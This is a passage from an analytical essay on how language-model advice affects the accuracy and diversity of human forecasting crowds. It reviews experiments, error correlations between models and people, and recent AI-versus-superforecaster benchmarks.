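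If the figures are errors of the median forecast, the results for the five questions other than Bitcoin resemble the example of the crowd with independent errors. Users of the noisy assistant had a lower mean error than the control group (0.47 against 0.67), but their crowd forecast would have been nearly twice as far from the truth (0.28 against 0.15). The crowd forecast of the superforecasting assistant's users would have been about as good as the control group's or slightly better.

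If they are medians of individual errors, they describe the typical participant instead of the crowd. In that case, the typical user of the noisy assistant did worse on the five questions than the typical member of the control group, even though the noisy group's mean error was lower. This is possible because a few wild answers raise a mean much more than a median. On this reading, the noisy assistant prevented many absurd answers but made ordinary ones worse. This fits what the errors on individual questions suggested about wild guesses, and it is evidence of harm that the means did not show.

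The error of a crowd's median forecast cannot exceed the median error of its members' forecasts. If the median forecast is 10 too high, at least half of the forecasts are at least 10 too high, so the median individual error is at least 10. Excluding Bitcoin, the average error of the median forecasts would therefore be at most 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.28 with the noisy one. These are only upper limits, so any of the three crowds could have been the most accurate.

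### Why the test does not measure diversity

Even a clear result on the median forecast's accuracy would not show whether the assistants made forecasts less diverse, which has to be measured from the individual forecasts. A crowd can become more accurate while its forecasts converge if its members improve, as happened in the crowd with shared errors. It can also become less accurate because its members get worse in unrelated ways.

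The published standard deviations are only weak evidence of convergence. Individual scores varied less in both assisted groups than in the control group on all six questions. On the question about flights, the standard deviation was 0.10 with the noisy assistant and 1.00 in the control group. But the scores measure only the size of each person's error, so a forecast that is 1,000 too high gets the same score as one that is 1,000 too low. Removing a few enormous answers would also reduce the variation without bringing ordinary forecasts closer together.

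The spread of the forecasts would be a better but still incomplete measure. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which studies crowds of language models, distinguishes spread from the kind of diversity that matters for averaging, which is weak correlation between members' errors. If people scatter widely around a model's forecast, their forecasts look diverse, but their average reproduces the model's error. To detect this, researchers would have to check whether people's errors correlate with the model's across many questions.

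Six questions are too few for that. People who use the same assistant share an error, and each question gives only one instance of it, however many people answer.

Schoenegger and colleagues say they remain largely agnostic about the effect on aggregate accuracy, but they also count the result as evidence against the worry that assistants homogenize forecasts. Their agnosticism is better supported than that conclusion. They did not find that both assistants consistently worsened the medians, but those medians are probably not crowd forecasts, and the trial did not measure homogenization.

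### An earlier experiment with images

An experiment in image classification, not forecasting, gives stronger evidence that shared advice can help individuals and harm groups. Fügener and colleagues recruited 458 people in August 2019 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and published the experiment in 2021. *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, which Fügener later wrote with Walzner and Gupta, reuses the data and describes the task. Everyone sorted the same 100 images into ten classes, such as "Swiss mountain dog", with 13 example pictures of each class as a guide. One group of 146 worked alone. Another 160 saw the class recommended by an image-recognition program, which was right on 77 of the 100 images. The remaining 152 saw both the recommendation and how certain the program was.

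The 2021 analysis found that AI recommendations made individuals more accurate and their choices more alike. People also lost some of their "unique human knowledge", meaning what they know and the AI does not. Groups simulated from the experimental data performed far worse with AI advice than without it.

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta also simulated crowds of one to ten people and fitted straight lines relating a crowd's accuracy on an image to the program's expected accuracy on it. Putting three values of the program's expected accuracy into those lines gives the following estimates.

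| Program's expected accuracy | One person alone | One person with AI | Ten people alone | Ten people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 68% | 84% | 70% |
| 77% | 68% | 81% | 87% | 84% |
| 95% | 73% | 94% | 89% | 99% |

At 77%, the program's accuracy over the whole set, advice raises one person's accuracy by 13 percentage points and lowers that of a crowd of ten by about 3. Going from one person to ten adds 19 points without advice and only 3 with it. By the same lines, crowds of up to six people do better with the AI and crowds of seven or more do better without it. On images that the program finds hard, the advice still helps an individual slightly, but a crowd of ten loses 14 points. On easy images, it helps both. (These are rough estimates, since straight lines fitted to 100 images can't capture every image well.)

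Walzner, Fuegener and Gupta (2022), in *Managing AI Advice in Crowd Decision-Making*, use a theoretical model and numerical experiments to show that the harm from wrong advice, relative to the benefit of right advice, grows with the size of the crowd. One person working alone on a hard image will often be wrong anyway, so wrong advice does little harm. A larger crowd would usually have been right without the advice, so wrong advice does more harm.

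People who also saw the program's certainty were about as accurate individually as those who saw only its recommendation. Fügener and colleagues conclude that seeing the certainty makes no meaningful difference, but their fitted lines suggest that it matters for larger crowds. At 77%, ten people who saw the certainty reach 87%, the same as ten people alone, and at 60% they reach 76% instead of 70%. People who saw it gave less weight to wrong advice, which would leave more of their own knowledge in the group's answer.

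When people sorting images follow a program that names the wrong breed, they all make the same mistake, whereas a forecaster can move partway to a model's number and keep part of a different opinion. A forecasting crowd may therefore lose less from each piece of bad advice, though it may also have many more than ten members.

### When AI advice makes errors less alike

AI advice sometimes reduces shared error. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, ran two field experiments in which medical students at a Chinese hospital judged whether nodules on 30 chest scans were cancerous. The AI was a diagnostic program that gave a probability of cancer and was 83% accurate on these scans. The first experiment had 84 students in each of four groups. For each mistake a student made, the researchers counted how many others in the group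 had made the same one. The average was 47 without AI and 26 when students had it during the diagnoses. Some of that fall came from students making fewer mistakes. Mistakes spread evenly over students and scans would have given averages of about 27 and 21, so the overlap above that level fell from about 20 to about 5. The researchers also simulated three-person committees that decided by majority vote. Committees without AI were right 70% of the time, 6 points less than if their members' errors had been independent, and those with AI were right 83% of the time, only 2 points less. Students who had AI only in training became more accurate individually, but their committees were still 7 points less accurate than they would have been with independent errors. In the second experiment, students who had used the AI for the first 15 scans kept some of the benefit on the last 15 without it. Their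 committees were 3 points below the accuracy expected with independent errors, compared with 5 for students who had never had AI.

Without AI, the students already shared many mistakes, like the crowd with shared errors in the halfway example. Their simulated committees diagnosed cancer on 42% of the benign scans without AI and on 13% with AI during the diagnoses. Students who had AI only during the diagnoses also disagreed with the program more often when it was wrong (67% of the time) than when it was right (23%). They could check its advice against the scan, whereas forecasters have no such check.

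## Do models and human forecasting communities already share their errors?

A model's advice helps a crowd less when the model makes the same mistakes as the crowd. Theodor Spiro looked for this overlap in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a preprint with three studies of questions from the forecasting community Metaculus. Spiro found that three leading models tended to miss on the same questions and found no clear sign that the community had moved toward the models' forecasts by early 2023, though both results need qualifying.

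### Three models on 568 questions

Spiro collected 568 yes-or-no questions that resolved between January 2019 and December 2025, each with at least 20 forecasters. In 2025, Spiro gave the questions and their background text to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked each model for a probability. A model's error on a question is its probability minus the outcome, so a forecast of 70% for an event that doesn't happen is an error of +0.7.

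The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82. The correlations for the other two pairs were about 0.75 and 0.74, and the mean was 0.77. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. By the formula for correlated errors, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 3/2.54, or about 1.2, independent ones, though Spiro gives 1.3. The published scores, biases and correlations imply that the average of the three models' forecasts would have a Brier score of about 0.150, which would improve little on Claude alone, at 0.161. The Metaculus community scored 0.084.

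Two forecasters can have highly correlated errors without thinking alike, because the same outcome enters both errors. Suppose that half of a set of events happen, and two people who know nothing about them each write down a random probability between 0% and 100%. When an event happens, both have guessed too low, and when it doesn't, both have guessed too high. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the guesses have a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, so the correlation between the two people's errors is

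$$r=\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.083}=0.75$$

Spiro measured almost the same correlation, 0.77, for the three models. That is still the right figure for working out how little averaging their forecasts would help, because averaging cannot remove the error caused by an unpredictable outcome. But it is weak evidence that the models reason alike. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, taken from earlier research, and did not calculate the correlation between Metaculus forecasters on these questions. Given what random guesses produce, that correlation could be far above 0.3.

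Unpredictable outcomes can't explain all of the overlap, however. The models' shared error variance was about 0.125, while the community's entire mean squared error was 0.084. A forecaster as well informed as the community could therefore have avoided about a third of the models' shared error. That third may come partly from common bias and partly from missing the same news, since the models saw only the question and its background.

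### Did the models already know the answers?

Many of the questions had resolved before the models' training ended, so the training data may have included the outcomes. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right with more than 95% confidence and repeated the analysis without those questions. The mean correlation was 0.78, practically the same as before.

This check could hardly have given a different result. On the flagged questions all three errors are close to zero, so they add little to either the models' common variation or their separate variation, and removing them leaves the ratio much as it was. The filter also misses outcomes that only one or two models knew. (The published scores don't quite fit together either. A flagged question must have a squared error below 0.0025 for each model, but the scores with and without those questions imply an average of about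 0.024 for GPT-4o and Claude.)

Using only questions that resolved after a model's stated training cutoff would be safer, but those cutoffs are unreliable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. The reply was that it had no information about a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They note that this could have been a guess, because newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

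### Correlation among newer models

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave four Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models only the wording of 3,000 Polymarket questions. They measured the correlation between models' squared errors, which is high when two models do badly on the same questions.

| Pairs of models | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Resolved from 30 June 2025 |
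|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Two Qwen models | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| One Claude and one Qwen | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| All pairs | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Errors overlap less between models from different companies than between models from the same company, so mixing companies has some benefit. The overlap is greater on recent questions, and Li and colleagues suggest that models facing unfamiliar events all hedge toward the same cautious probabilities. The Claude models' Brier scores on these questions, 0.183 to 0.192, were only slightly better than the 0.216 from forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" on every question. Forecasters who all stay near that frequency will all have small errors when the more common outcome occurs and large ones otherwise, so the outcome inflates this measure too.

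Li and colleagues treat the recent questions as new to all four Claude models, but about 480 of the roughly 1,150 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered had resolved by January 2026, which they list as its training cutoff. If Sonnet 4.6 remembered some of those outcomes and the other models did not, the correlation on questions new to all four may be even higher.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Igor Douven tested whether the remaining differences between models are useful. He asked 15 models about events from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and focused on 94 questions that resolved after every model's stated cutoff. The plain average of the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A logistic regression that learned how much weight to give each model from 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. It gave nine models negative weights, so a higher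 forecast from any of them lowered the combined forecast.

The weights tended to be larger for models whose errors were less like the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48). They were almost unrelated to the models' accuracy. Douven concludes that the formula works because the models' errors differ. That is plausible, but with 15 models a correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance. And because a score of 0.241 is only slightly better than the score from always answering 50%, part of the gain may have come from moving overconfident forecasts toward 50%.

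### Do people make the same mistakes as models?

Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, provide the comparison that Spiro's first study lacks, because they measured people and models in the same way on the same items. The task was not forecasting. Participants judged whether news headlines were genuine or whether researchers had swapped the groups they mentioned, such as men and women. To measure agreement in errors, Abels and Lenaerts compared judges in pairs. If both judges get $a$ headlines right and $b$ wrong, while only the first is right on $c$ and only the second on $d$, their agreement is

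$$Q=\frac{ab-cd}{ab+cd}$$

If two judges each get 60 of 100 headlines right, and 45 of those are the same headlines, then both are wrong on 25 and only one is right on 30. Their Q is 0.67. Two random guessers would average a Q of about 0, so a high Q here is better evidence of shared mistakes than a high correlation in Spiro's study.

The average Q was 0.855 among 18 models and 0.387 among people. In mixed groups it was 0.548, but that average includes pairs of models and pairs of people. If half the members of those groups were models, the figure for one person and one model would be about 0.5. A person and a model therefore shared more mistakes than two people did but far fewer than two models did.

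Some of the shared mistakes look like human prejudices. On average, people rated genuine headlines with good news about White people 0.17 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than genuine headlines with good news about African Americans. For groups of eight models, the gap was 0.24. Averaging the models could not remove this bias because nearly all of them had it.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, directly measured the correlation between human and model errors, using GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It was 0.216 for the effects found in 43 social-science survey experiments and 0.963 on ForecastBench. A correlation as high as the one on ForecastBench would leave people with almost nothing to add to the models' forecasts.

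The second figure is hard to believe. The people in that dataset had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice what they would have scored by answering 50% to every question, and the model scored 0.451. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian more than halved its error, to 0.216. These numbers suggest a fault in the data or the scoring. For example, if the outcomes of many questions were coded the wrong way round, people and models would both appear badly wrong on them, and that alone would bring the correlation close to 1. The survey-experiment figure has no such obvious problem, but it comes from a narrow kind of prediction.

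### Biases by topic, before and after ChatGPT

In another of the three studies, Spiro compared the biases of the models and the Metaculus community by topic. Bias is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened, so a positive figure means forecasters overestimated how often the answer would be "yes". Spiro calculated the community's bias separately for questions that resolved before and after November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The table gives the biases in percentage points, with the number of questions in brackets.

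| Topic | Models | Community before the launch | Community after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 (16) | −8.1 (8) |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 (31) | +2.7 (15) |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 (34) | +16.8 (6) |
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 (20) | +1.7 (11) |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 (90) | −6.5 (19) |

The correlation across topics between the community's biases and the models' fell from 0.87 before the launch to −0.28 after it. It should have risen if forecasters had absorbed the models' biases. Spiro infers that the models had learned biases people already held, and suggests that Metaculus forecasters may later have corrected for them.

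Five topics are too few to support this. Leaving out technology, which had 16 early questions, lowers the first correlation from 0.87 to 0.55. The later figures for technology and health are based on eight and six questions, so few that a couple of surprising outcomes can change the sign. Spiro's permutation test, which compares the change with what random reshuffling produces, gave no evidence that the resemblance had changed (p = 0.92).

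The comparison also seems biased towards finding a closer match in the earlier period. Spiro lists one model bias per topic, apparently for both periods together, and about three quarters of the questions resolved before the launch, so the models' biases and the community's early biases come largely from the same questions. If unusually few of the technology events happened, both would look too optimistic about technology. The community's later biases come from different questions with different outcomes, so they should resemble the models' biases less even if nobody's thinking changed. Models probably do inherit human biases, but the headline experiment is better evidence for this.

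### Did the community move toward the models?

Spiro's most direct test of influence uses 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. For each, Spiro took the last community forecast before 1 November 2022 and the first one after 1 February 2023. If the earlier community forecast was 40% and the models' forecast was 60%, influence from the models should have raised the later community forecast.

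The community did tend to move in the models' direction (r = 0.20, p = 0.007). But news that pointed toward the eventual outcome could have moved people the same way without any influence from a model, so Spiro fitted a regression that includes the outcome:

$$\text{change}=-0.015+0.061\,(\text{outcome}-\text{earlier forecast})+0.023\,(\text{model forecast}-\text{earlier forecast})$$

The last coefficient works like a weight of advice for the whole community. By this estimate, the community moved 2.3% of the way to the models' forecast, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7% to 7.3%, so the result is compatible with no influence (p = 0.36).

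It is also compatible with models having a fair amount of influence on forecasters. In the city manager game, people moved about 40% of the way to the advice. If Metaculus forecasters who consulted a model did the same, and the community forecast were a simple mean, 18% of them would have had to consult one to move it by 7.3%. The real community forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. A minority that copies a model may barely shift a median, so even more people could have used models without it showing in the data.

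The study had about 23% power, meaning a 23% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.023. Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would be enough, but by the same method, 500 questions would raise the power only to about 46%. Reaching the usual target of 80% would take roughly 1,300. Spiro also reports that the variance of the community forecasts did not change, but this is the variance between questions, so individual forecasters could have become much more alike without affecting it.

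Controlling for the outcome does not fully separate influence from news. All of these questions resolved after June 2023, and news over the winter may have suggested a different outcome from the one that occurred. Suppose a court ruling in January made a merger look likely, but the merger collapsed in August. The community would have moved toward "yes" in January, and a model exposed to news of the ruling might also have given "yes" a higher probability. The regression could then count the community's reaction to the ruling as movement toward the model.

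### Why the null result says little about today

The comparison stops about two months after ChatGPT's launch. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Claude model were not yet available in February 2023, so Spiro was looking for movement toward forecasts that nobody could have seen. The original ChatGPT's forecasts may have been quite different. Even a large and precise study of this period would mostly show that people had not changed their habits within weeks.

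Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to the models. Their community forecast was much more accurate than any of the three models, and many of them are experienced and track their own scores. Spiro acknowledges that less expert users might behave differently. Experts also have more reason to defer now that some models forecast about as well as superforecasters.

Spiro did not count how many Metaculus forecasters used a model, so a coefficient near zero could mean that hardly anyone had tried one or that many had tried one and ignored its forecasts. In these two cases, the community would probably respond very differently to a better model. The preprint also has a single author and some inconsistent figures (the topic table contains 250 questions, while the text gives 259), so its results need independent replication before anyone relies on them heavily.

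### When the model has read the crowd's forecasts

Human forecasts can also influence models. Prediction platforms publish their forecasts, and people discuss them online, so a model may have been exposed to the crowd's forecast before making its own. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a Manifold question on whether an AI system would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A model trained later could have learned both the price and the arguments, and a model with a search tool could look up the current price.

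This makes some comparisons with human crowds circular. On ForecastBench, for example, an entrant can score well by copying the market price. Restricting a model's search to older pages does not reliably solve this. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and allowed only results from before October 2024. The search returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the prize, which the committee announced that October.

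Copying also changes what agreement means. Suppose a crowd gives an event a 70% chance, and a model asked separately gives 70% too. If each had started from 50% and reached 70% through evidence of its own, the odds from the two sources should be multiplied:

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 5.4$$

Odds of 5.4 to 1 are a probability of about 84%, so the agreement would be a good reason for more confidence. But if the model got its 70% from the crowd, the right forecast is still 70%. Someone who sees only the two matching numbers cannot tell which case applies.

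Forecasters who consult the model can then bring the copied price back into their own forecasts. Suppose a market stands at 60%, and a trader who has already taken that price into account puts the chance at 80%. She asks a model, which has found the market price and also answers 60%. If she treats this answer as a second source and moves 40% of the way toward it, she ends at 72%. She has counted the market price twice and given less weight to what she knew.

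Paleka and colleagues show that models could copy human forecasts but do not measure how often this happens. Some evidence suggests that models without a search tool copy much less than they could. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven looked up the Manifold price of each question at each model's training cutoff. A model that had memorised and repeated those prices would have matched the market's score. Every model did worse, with Brier scores 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's. The models were therefore not reproducing the crowd's forecasts, though they may have absorbed its general opinion on some questions.

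Models can also draw on training data about how people behaved in earlier experiments. *Machine Spirits* (2026) describes a simulated asset market in which models predicted prices and gave reasons. The word "laboratory" appeared 311 times in 1,800 justifications by OpenAI's o3. The justifications also mentioned previous experiments and named a researcher in the field. The model may have been predicting what people in such an experiment would do. If so, any similarity between its forecasts and theirs would come partly from recall of earlier results.

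Without search, a model is less likely to copy the current market price, but it also misses the day's news. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, argues that advanced search is critical to accuracy on a wide range of markets. Paleka and colleagues propose giving the model the market price openly and measuring how much it improves on that price. A model that only copied the price would show no improvement.

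## Does an assisted human forecast add anything to the model's own?

Combining human and model forecasts that were made separately usually improves accuracy a little. It is still unclear whether people add anything after they have consulted the model. None of the experiments with language-model assistants, from Schoenegger and colleagues' trial to Ming's pilot, published the comparison that would answer this question.

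### The added-information test

Paleka and colleagues suggested showing models the market price and measuring how much they improve on it. The same idea can be used to test what people add to a model's forecast. A researcher takes a set of resolved questions, each with a model forecast and a human aggregate, and predicts the outcomes first from the model forecast alone and then from both. If the two together predict better on questions not used in the fitting, the people had evidence that the model lacked, and the size of the improvement measures how useful that evidence was.

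Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out the mathematics for a model that joins an existing market or crowd forecast. Swapping the roles gives the version for people. Let $m$ be the model forecast, $a$ the human aggregate and $y$ the outcome, and mix the two forecasts with a weight $\lambda$ on the people:

$$\text{combined}=m+\lambda(a-m)$$

A $\lambda$ of 0 keeps the model forecast, 1 replaces it with the people's, and 0.5 averages the two. The best weight, and the amount by which it lowers the expected Brier score, are

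$$\lambda^{*}=-\frac{E[(a-m)(m-y)]}{E[(a-m)^2]}\qquad\qquad \text{gain}=\frac{\big(E[(a-m)(m-y)]\big)^2}{E[(a-m)^2]}$$

The numerator of each fraction depends on whether people's disagreements with the model tend to correct its errors. If people tend to forecast lower than the model when it is too high and higher when it is too low, the best weight on their forecasts is positive. People who disagree with the model often but at random add nothing to its forecast.

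In the invented example, Ben, the unassisted forecaster, gave event A 90% and event B 50%, while the model gave them 60% and 90%. Both events happened. The best weight on Ben's forecasts is 0.32, which lowers the model's Brier score from 0.085 to 0.072, slightly better than the 0.076 from a plain average. Anna copied the model, so $a-m$ is zero on both events and the score stays at 0.085 whatever weight her forecasts get.

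The researcher should measure the gain on fresh questions. On the questions used to choose $\lambda$, adding another forecast can never make the fit worse, because she could always set $\lambda$ to 0, so even random numbers would usually appear to help slightly.

She should also correct the model's calibration before adding the human forecasts. Suppose a model gives 95% to every event in a group of which 80% happen, and people give 65% to all of them. Averaging the two forecasts gives 80% and lowers the Brier score from 0.1825 to 0.16, although the people knew nothing about any particular event. Lowering every model forecast by 15 points would have given the same score.

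The comparison also depends on when each forecast was made. According to Dominus, ForecastBench shows entrants a market price that is ten days old when their forecasts are due. An entrant who looked up the current price could beat the old one without any insight into the question. People who forecast a week after the model would have a similar advantage, and a careless researcher would mistake the benefit of that week's news for human judgement.

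### Why agreement and accuracy don't answer the question

Suppose again that 100 people each move halfway to a model's forecast, and that their own errors are either independent or partly shared. The table shows what a researcher would find in each case.

| | Independent errors | Some shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the assisted crowd's error and the model's | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Error variance, model alone | 0.250 | 0.250 |
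| Error variance, assisted crowd | 0.065 | 0.115 |
| Error variance, crowd before the advice | 0.010 | 0.208 |
| Error variance, best mix of model and crowd | 0.010 | 0.114 |

This crowd has far more information than the model, even though its assisted forecast has a correlation of 0.98 with the model. The crowd's own error is so small that nearly all the error left in the assisted forecast came from the model. The crowd with shared errors has much less to contribute, yet its correlation with the model is lower. A crowd that knew nothing and copied the model would have a correlation of 1, which is hard to distinguish from 0.98 in a real dataset.

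The assisted crowd's accuracy is a better guide, but only when the crowd is more accurate than the calibrated model. The crowd must then have something to add, because replacing the model's forecast with the crowd's is already an improvement. A less accurate crowd may still have something to add. One person from the example who moves halfway to the model's forecast has an error variance of 0.3125, worse than the model's 0.25, yet a mix with a weight of 0.4 on her assisted forecast and 0.6 on the model's has an error variance of 0.20. Tiwari and colleagues call a lead in accuracy the "replacement advantage" and the benefit of mixing the "combination value".

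An improvement over the unassisted crowd says even less about added information, since copying a good model is enough to produce it.

### Recovering the crowd's own view

If everybody gives the model the weight $w$, the assisted aggregate is $w$ times the model forecast plus $1-w$ times what the crowd would have said by itself. Anyone who knows $w$ can solve for the crowd's own view:

$$\text{own view}=\frac{\text{assisted}-w\times\text{model}}{1-w}$$

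If the model's forecast is 60%, the assisted crowd's is 50% and $w$ is 0.5, the crowd's own forecast was (50 − 30)/0.5, or 40%. In the example with independent errors, this calculation reduces the error variance from 0.065 back to 0.010. Moving toward the model made the crowd's forecasts depend on it, but they still contained all of the crowd's information.

For a crowd with shared errors, removing the model's influence from the assisted forecast has hardly any benefit. An equal mix of the crowd's own view and the model's forecast is close to the best one, and the crowd's own view, at 0.208, is less accurate than its assisted forecast. That view is still useful for combining with a different model or checking the original one.

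The added-information test doesn't require knowing $w$. The gap between the assisted forecast and the model's is $1-w$ times the gap before the advice. Multiplying every gap by $1-w$ divides the best $\lambda$ by $1-w$ and leaves the gain unchanged. In the example with independent errors, the best weight rises from 0.96 for the unassisted crowd to 1.92 for the assisted crowd. A weight above 1 means that the combined forecast should be further from the model's than the crowd's is, because the crowd moved too far toward the model.

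These results depend on $w$ being the same on every question. If people move 30% of the way to the model on half the questions and 70% on the other half, and we can't tell which questions are which, the average weight is still 0.5, but the best mix of the model and the assisted crowd has an error variance of 0.043 instead of 0.010. Using the formula with a weight of 0.5 gives a "recovered" view with an error variance of 0.052. This recovered view is much better than the model alone, but it loses most of the advantage that the crowd's unassisted view had over its assisted forecast.

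The formula's estimate is less distorted when reliance on the model varies between people than when it varies between questions. If 50 of the 100 people always copy the model and the other 50 always ignore it, the formula recovers the average view of the 50 who ignored it. The error variance of that estimate is 0.02, as expected from a crowd half the size.

A wrong guess about $w$ can also give impossible results. If the model is at 60% and the assisted crowd at 50%, a weight of 0.5 implies that the crowd's own view was 40%, a weight of 0.8 implies 10%, and a weight of 0.9 implies −40%. High weights also magnify small errors. At 0.9, a 2-point rounding error in the assisted forecast becomes a 20-point error in the recovered view. In the city manager game, the two ways of calculating the average weight on a personal AI gave 0.41 and 0.55, which suggests how uncertain an estimate of $w$ can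 be.

No formula can recover evidence that people never collected. Suppose a forecaster would normally read the local newspapers before predicting a port strike, but accepts the model's summary instead. Her own view, if she has one, is now a vague impression, and recovering it exactly would be of little use. Her weight of advice might still be the same as when she did the reading. The model could also help her add evidence, because getting the background quickly may give her time to find something it missed. Only the added-information test, run on assisted and unassisted forecasts of the same questions, could show which happens more often.

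Copying can also be harmless if people do it selectively. A forecaster who copies the model only on questions she knows nothing about withholds no useful information. Her forecasts may be especially informative when they differ from the model's.

### How good are the models now?

The better the model, the more accurate or unusual people's information has to be to improve the combined forecast. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. A test of equal accuracy gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries. The benchmark could not detect a difference, though one may exist, and the institute describes the evidence as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

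The strength of the evidence varies with the type of question. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for questions generated from data series, such as share prices. The institute thinks these questions favour models, which can look up a lot of data and calculate base rates. On questions drawn from prediction platforms, which more often concern one-off events, Cassi AI's system was the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters' median.

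Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and seldom updated. Superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts and revise them as news arrives, and teams have outperformed individuals in randomized trials. The AI systems now answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered, so the benchmark adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that each adjustment adds uncertainty. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that the human forecasts are old and says that its extrapolation is becoming less reliable.

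Metaculus provides a more direct comparison by having ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points a question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. That p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the result is compatible with a lead of roughly six points for either side.

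| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of 0 would be a tie. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score, which makes it more precise evidence of near-equality than the summer score. The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but the change from spring to summer could easily be chance. Wilson reports that individual professionals still took the top four places on a combined leaderboard in the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best.

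Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says such contests are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests, and that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the Metaculus professionals do this too, the tournament compares AI-assisted people with models, and some of the professionals' accuracy may come from models like the ones they compete against.

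Models can also depend on human forecasts. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions, in which the system did as well as the market but no better. According to its written rationale for one forecast, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. If a model starts from the market price, the added-information test may show that the price adds nothing to the model's forecast. The model could still need the traders, because the test measures only what people add to the information the model already has.

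AI's parity with human forecasters may not extend to conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such forecasts about a year before the post, and that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. Experts who spoke to the blog's author thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions.

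### How much room does parity leave?

Combining two equally accurate forecasts can help a great deal if their errors differ. The table shows the most that giving the human aggregate a positive weight can reduce the model's error variance, assuming neither forecast is biased. The "typical miss" is the square root of the error variance.

| People's typical miss, relative to the model's | Error correlation 0.2 | Error correlation 0.5 | Error correlation 0.8 |
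|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 1.25 times as large | 27% | 11% | 0% |
| 1.5 times as large | 18% | 4% | 0% |
| Twice as large | 9% | 0% | 0% |

The gain disappears when the error correlation reaches the model's typical miss divided by the people's. For example, people who miss by twice as much as the model need an error correlation below 0.5 to be worth including. People who are as accurate as the model can help considerably if their errors are different enough, but when the model is much more accurate, only people with unusual information can help. The Metaculus results don't include the correlation between the professionals' errors and the bots', so they can't be used to tell which row and column apply.

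For yes-or-no events, the errors of the two forecasts are usually highly correlated because a surprising outcome makes both errors larger. Gains in practice are therefore probably closer to those on the right-hand side of the table.

### Combining forecasts made separately

Tiwari and colleagues ran the largest of the recent tests. They collected 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions that already had an outside forecast, which came from a prediction market for 2,941 questions, a forecasting crowd for 1,513 and statistical formulas for the remaining 520. They then asked four openly available models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two of Meta's Llama models, for a probability. They gave the models the question, its date and its resolution criteria, but no search tool or outside forecast.

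The traders and forecasters could not have seen these model forecasts, because the researchers produced the forecasts after the events. Some traders and forecasters may have consulted these or other language models themselves, but nobody recorded whether they did.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.0946 |
| Best combination of the four models | 0.0873 |
| Outside forecast, calibrated | 0.0757 |
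| Outside forecast and models combined | 0.0732 |

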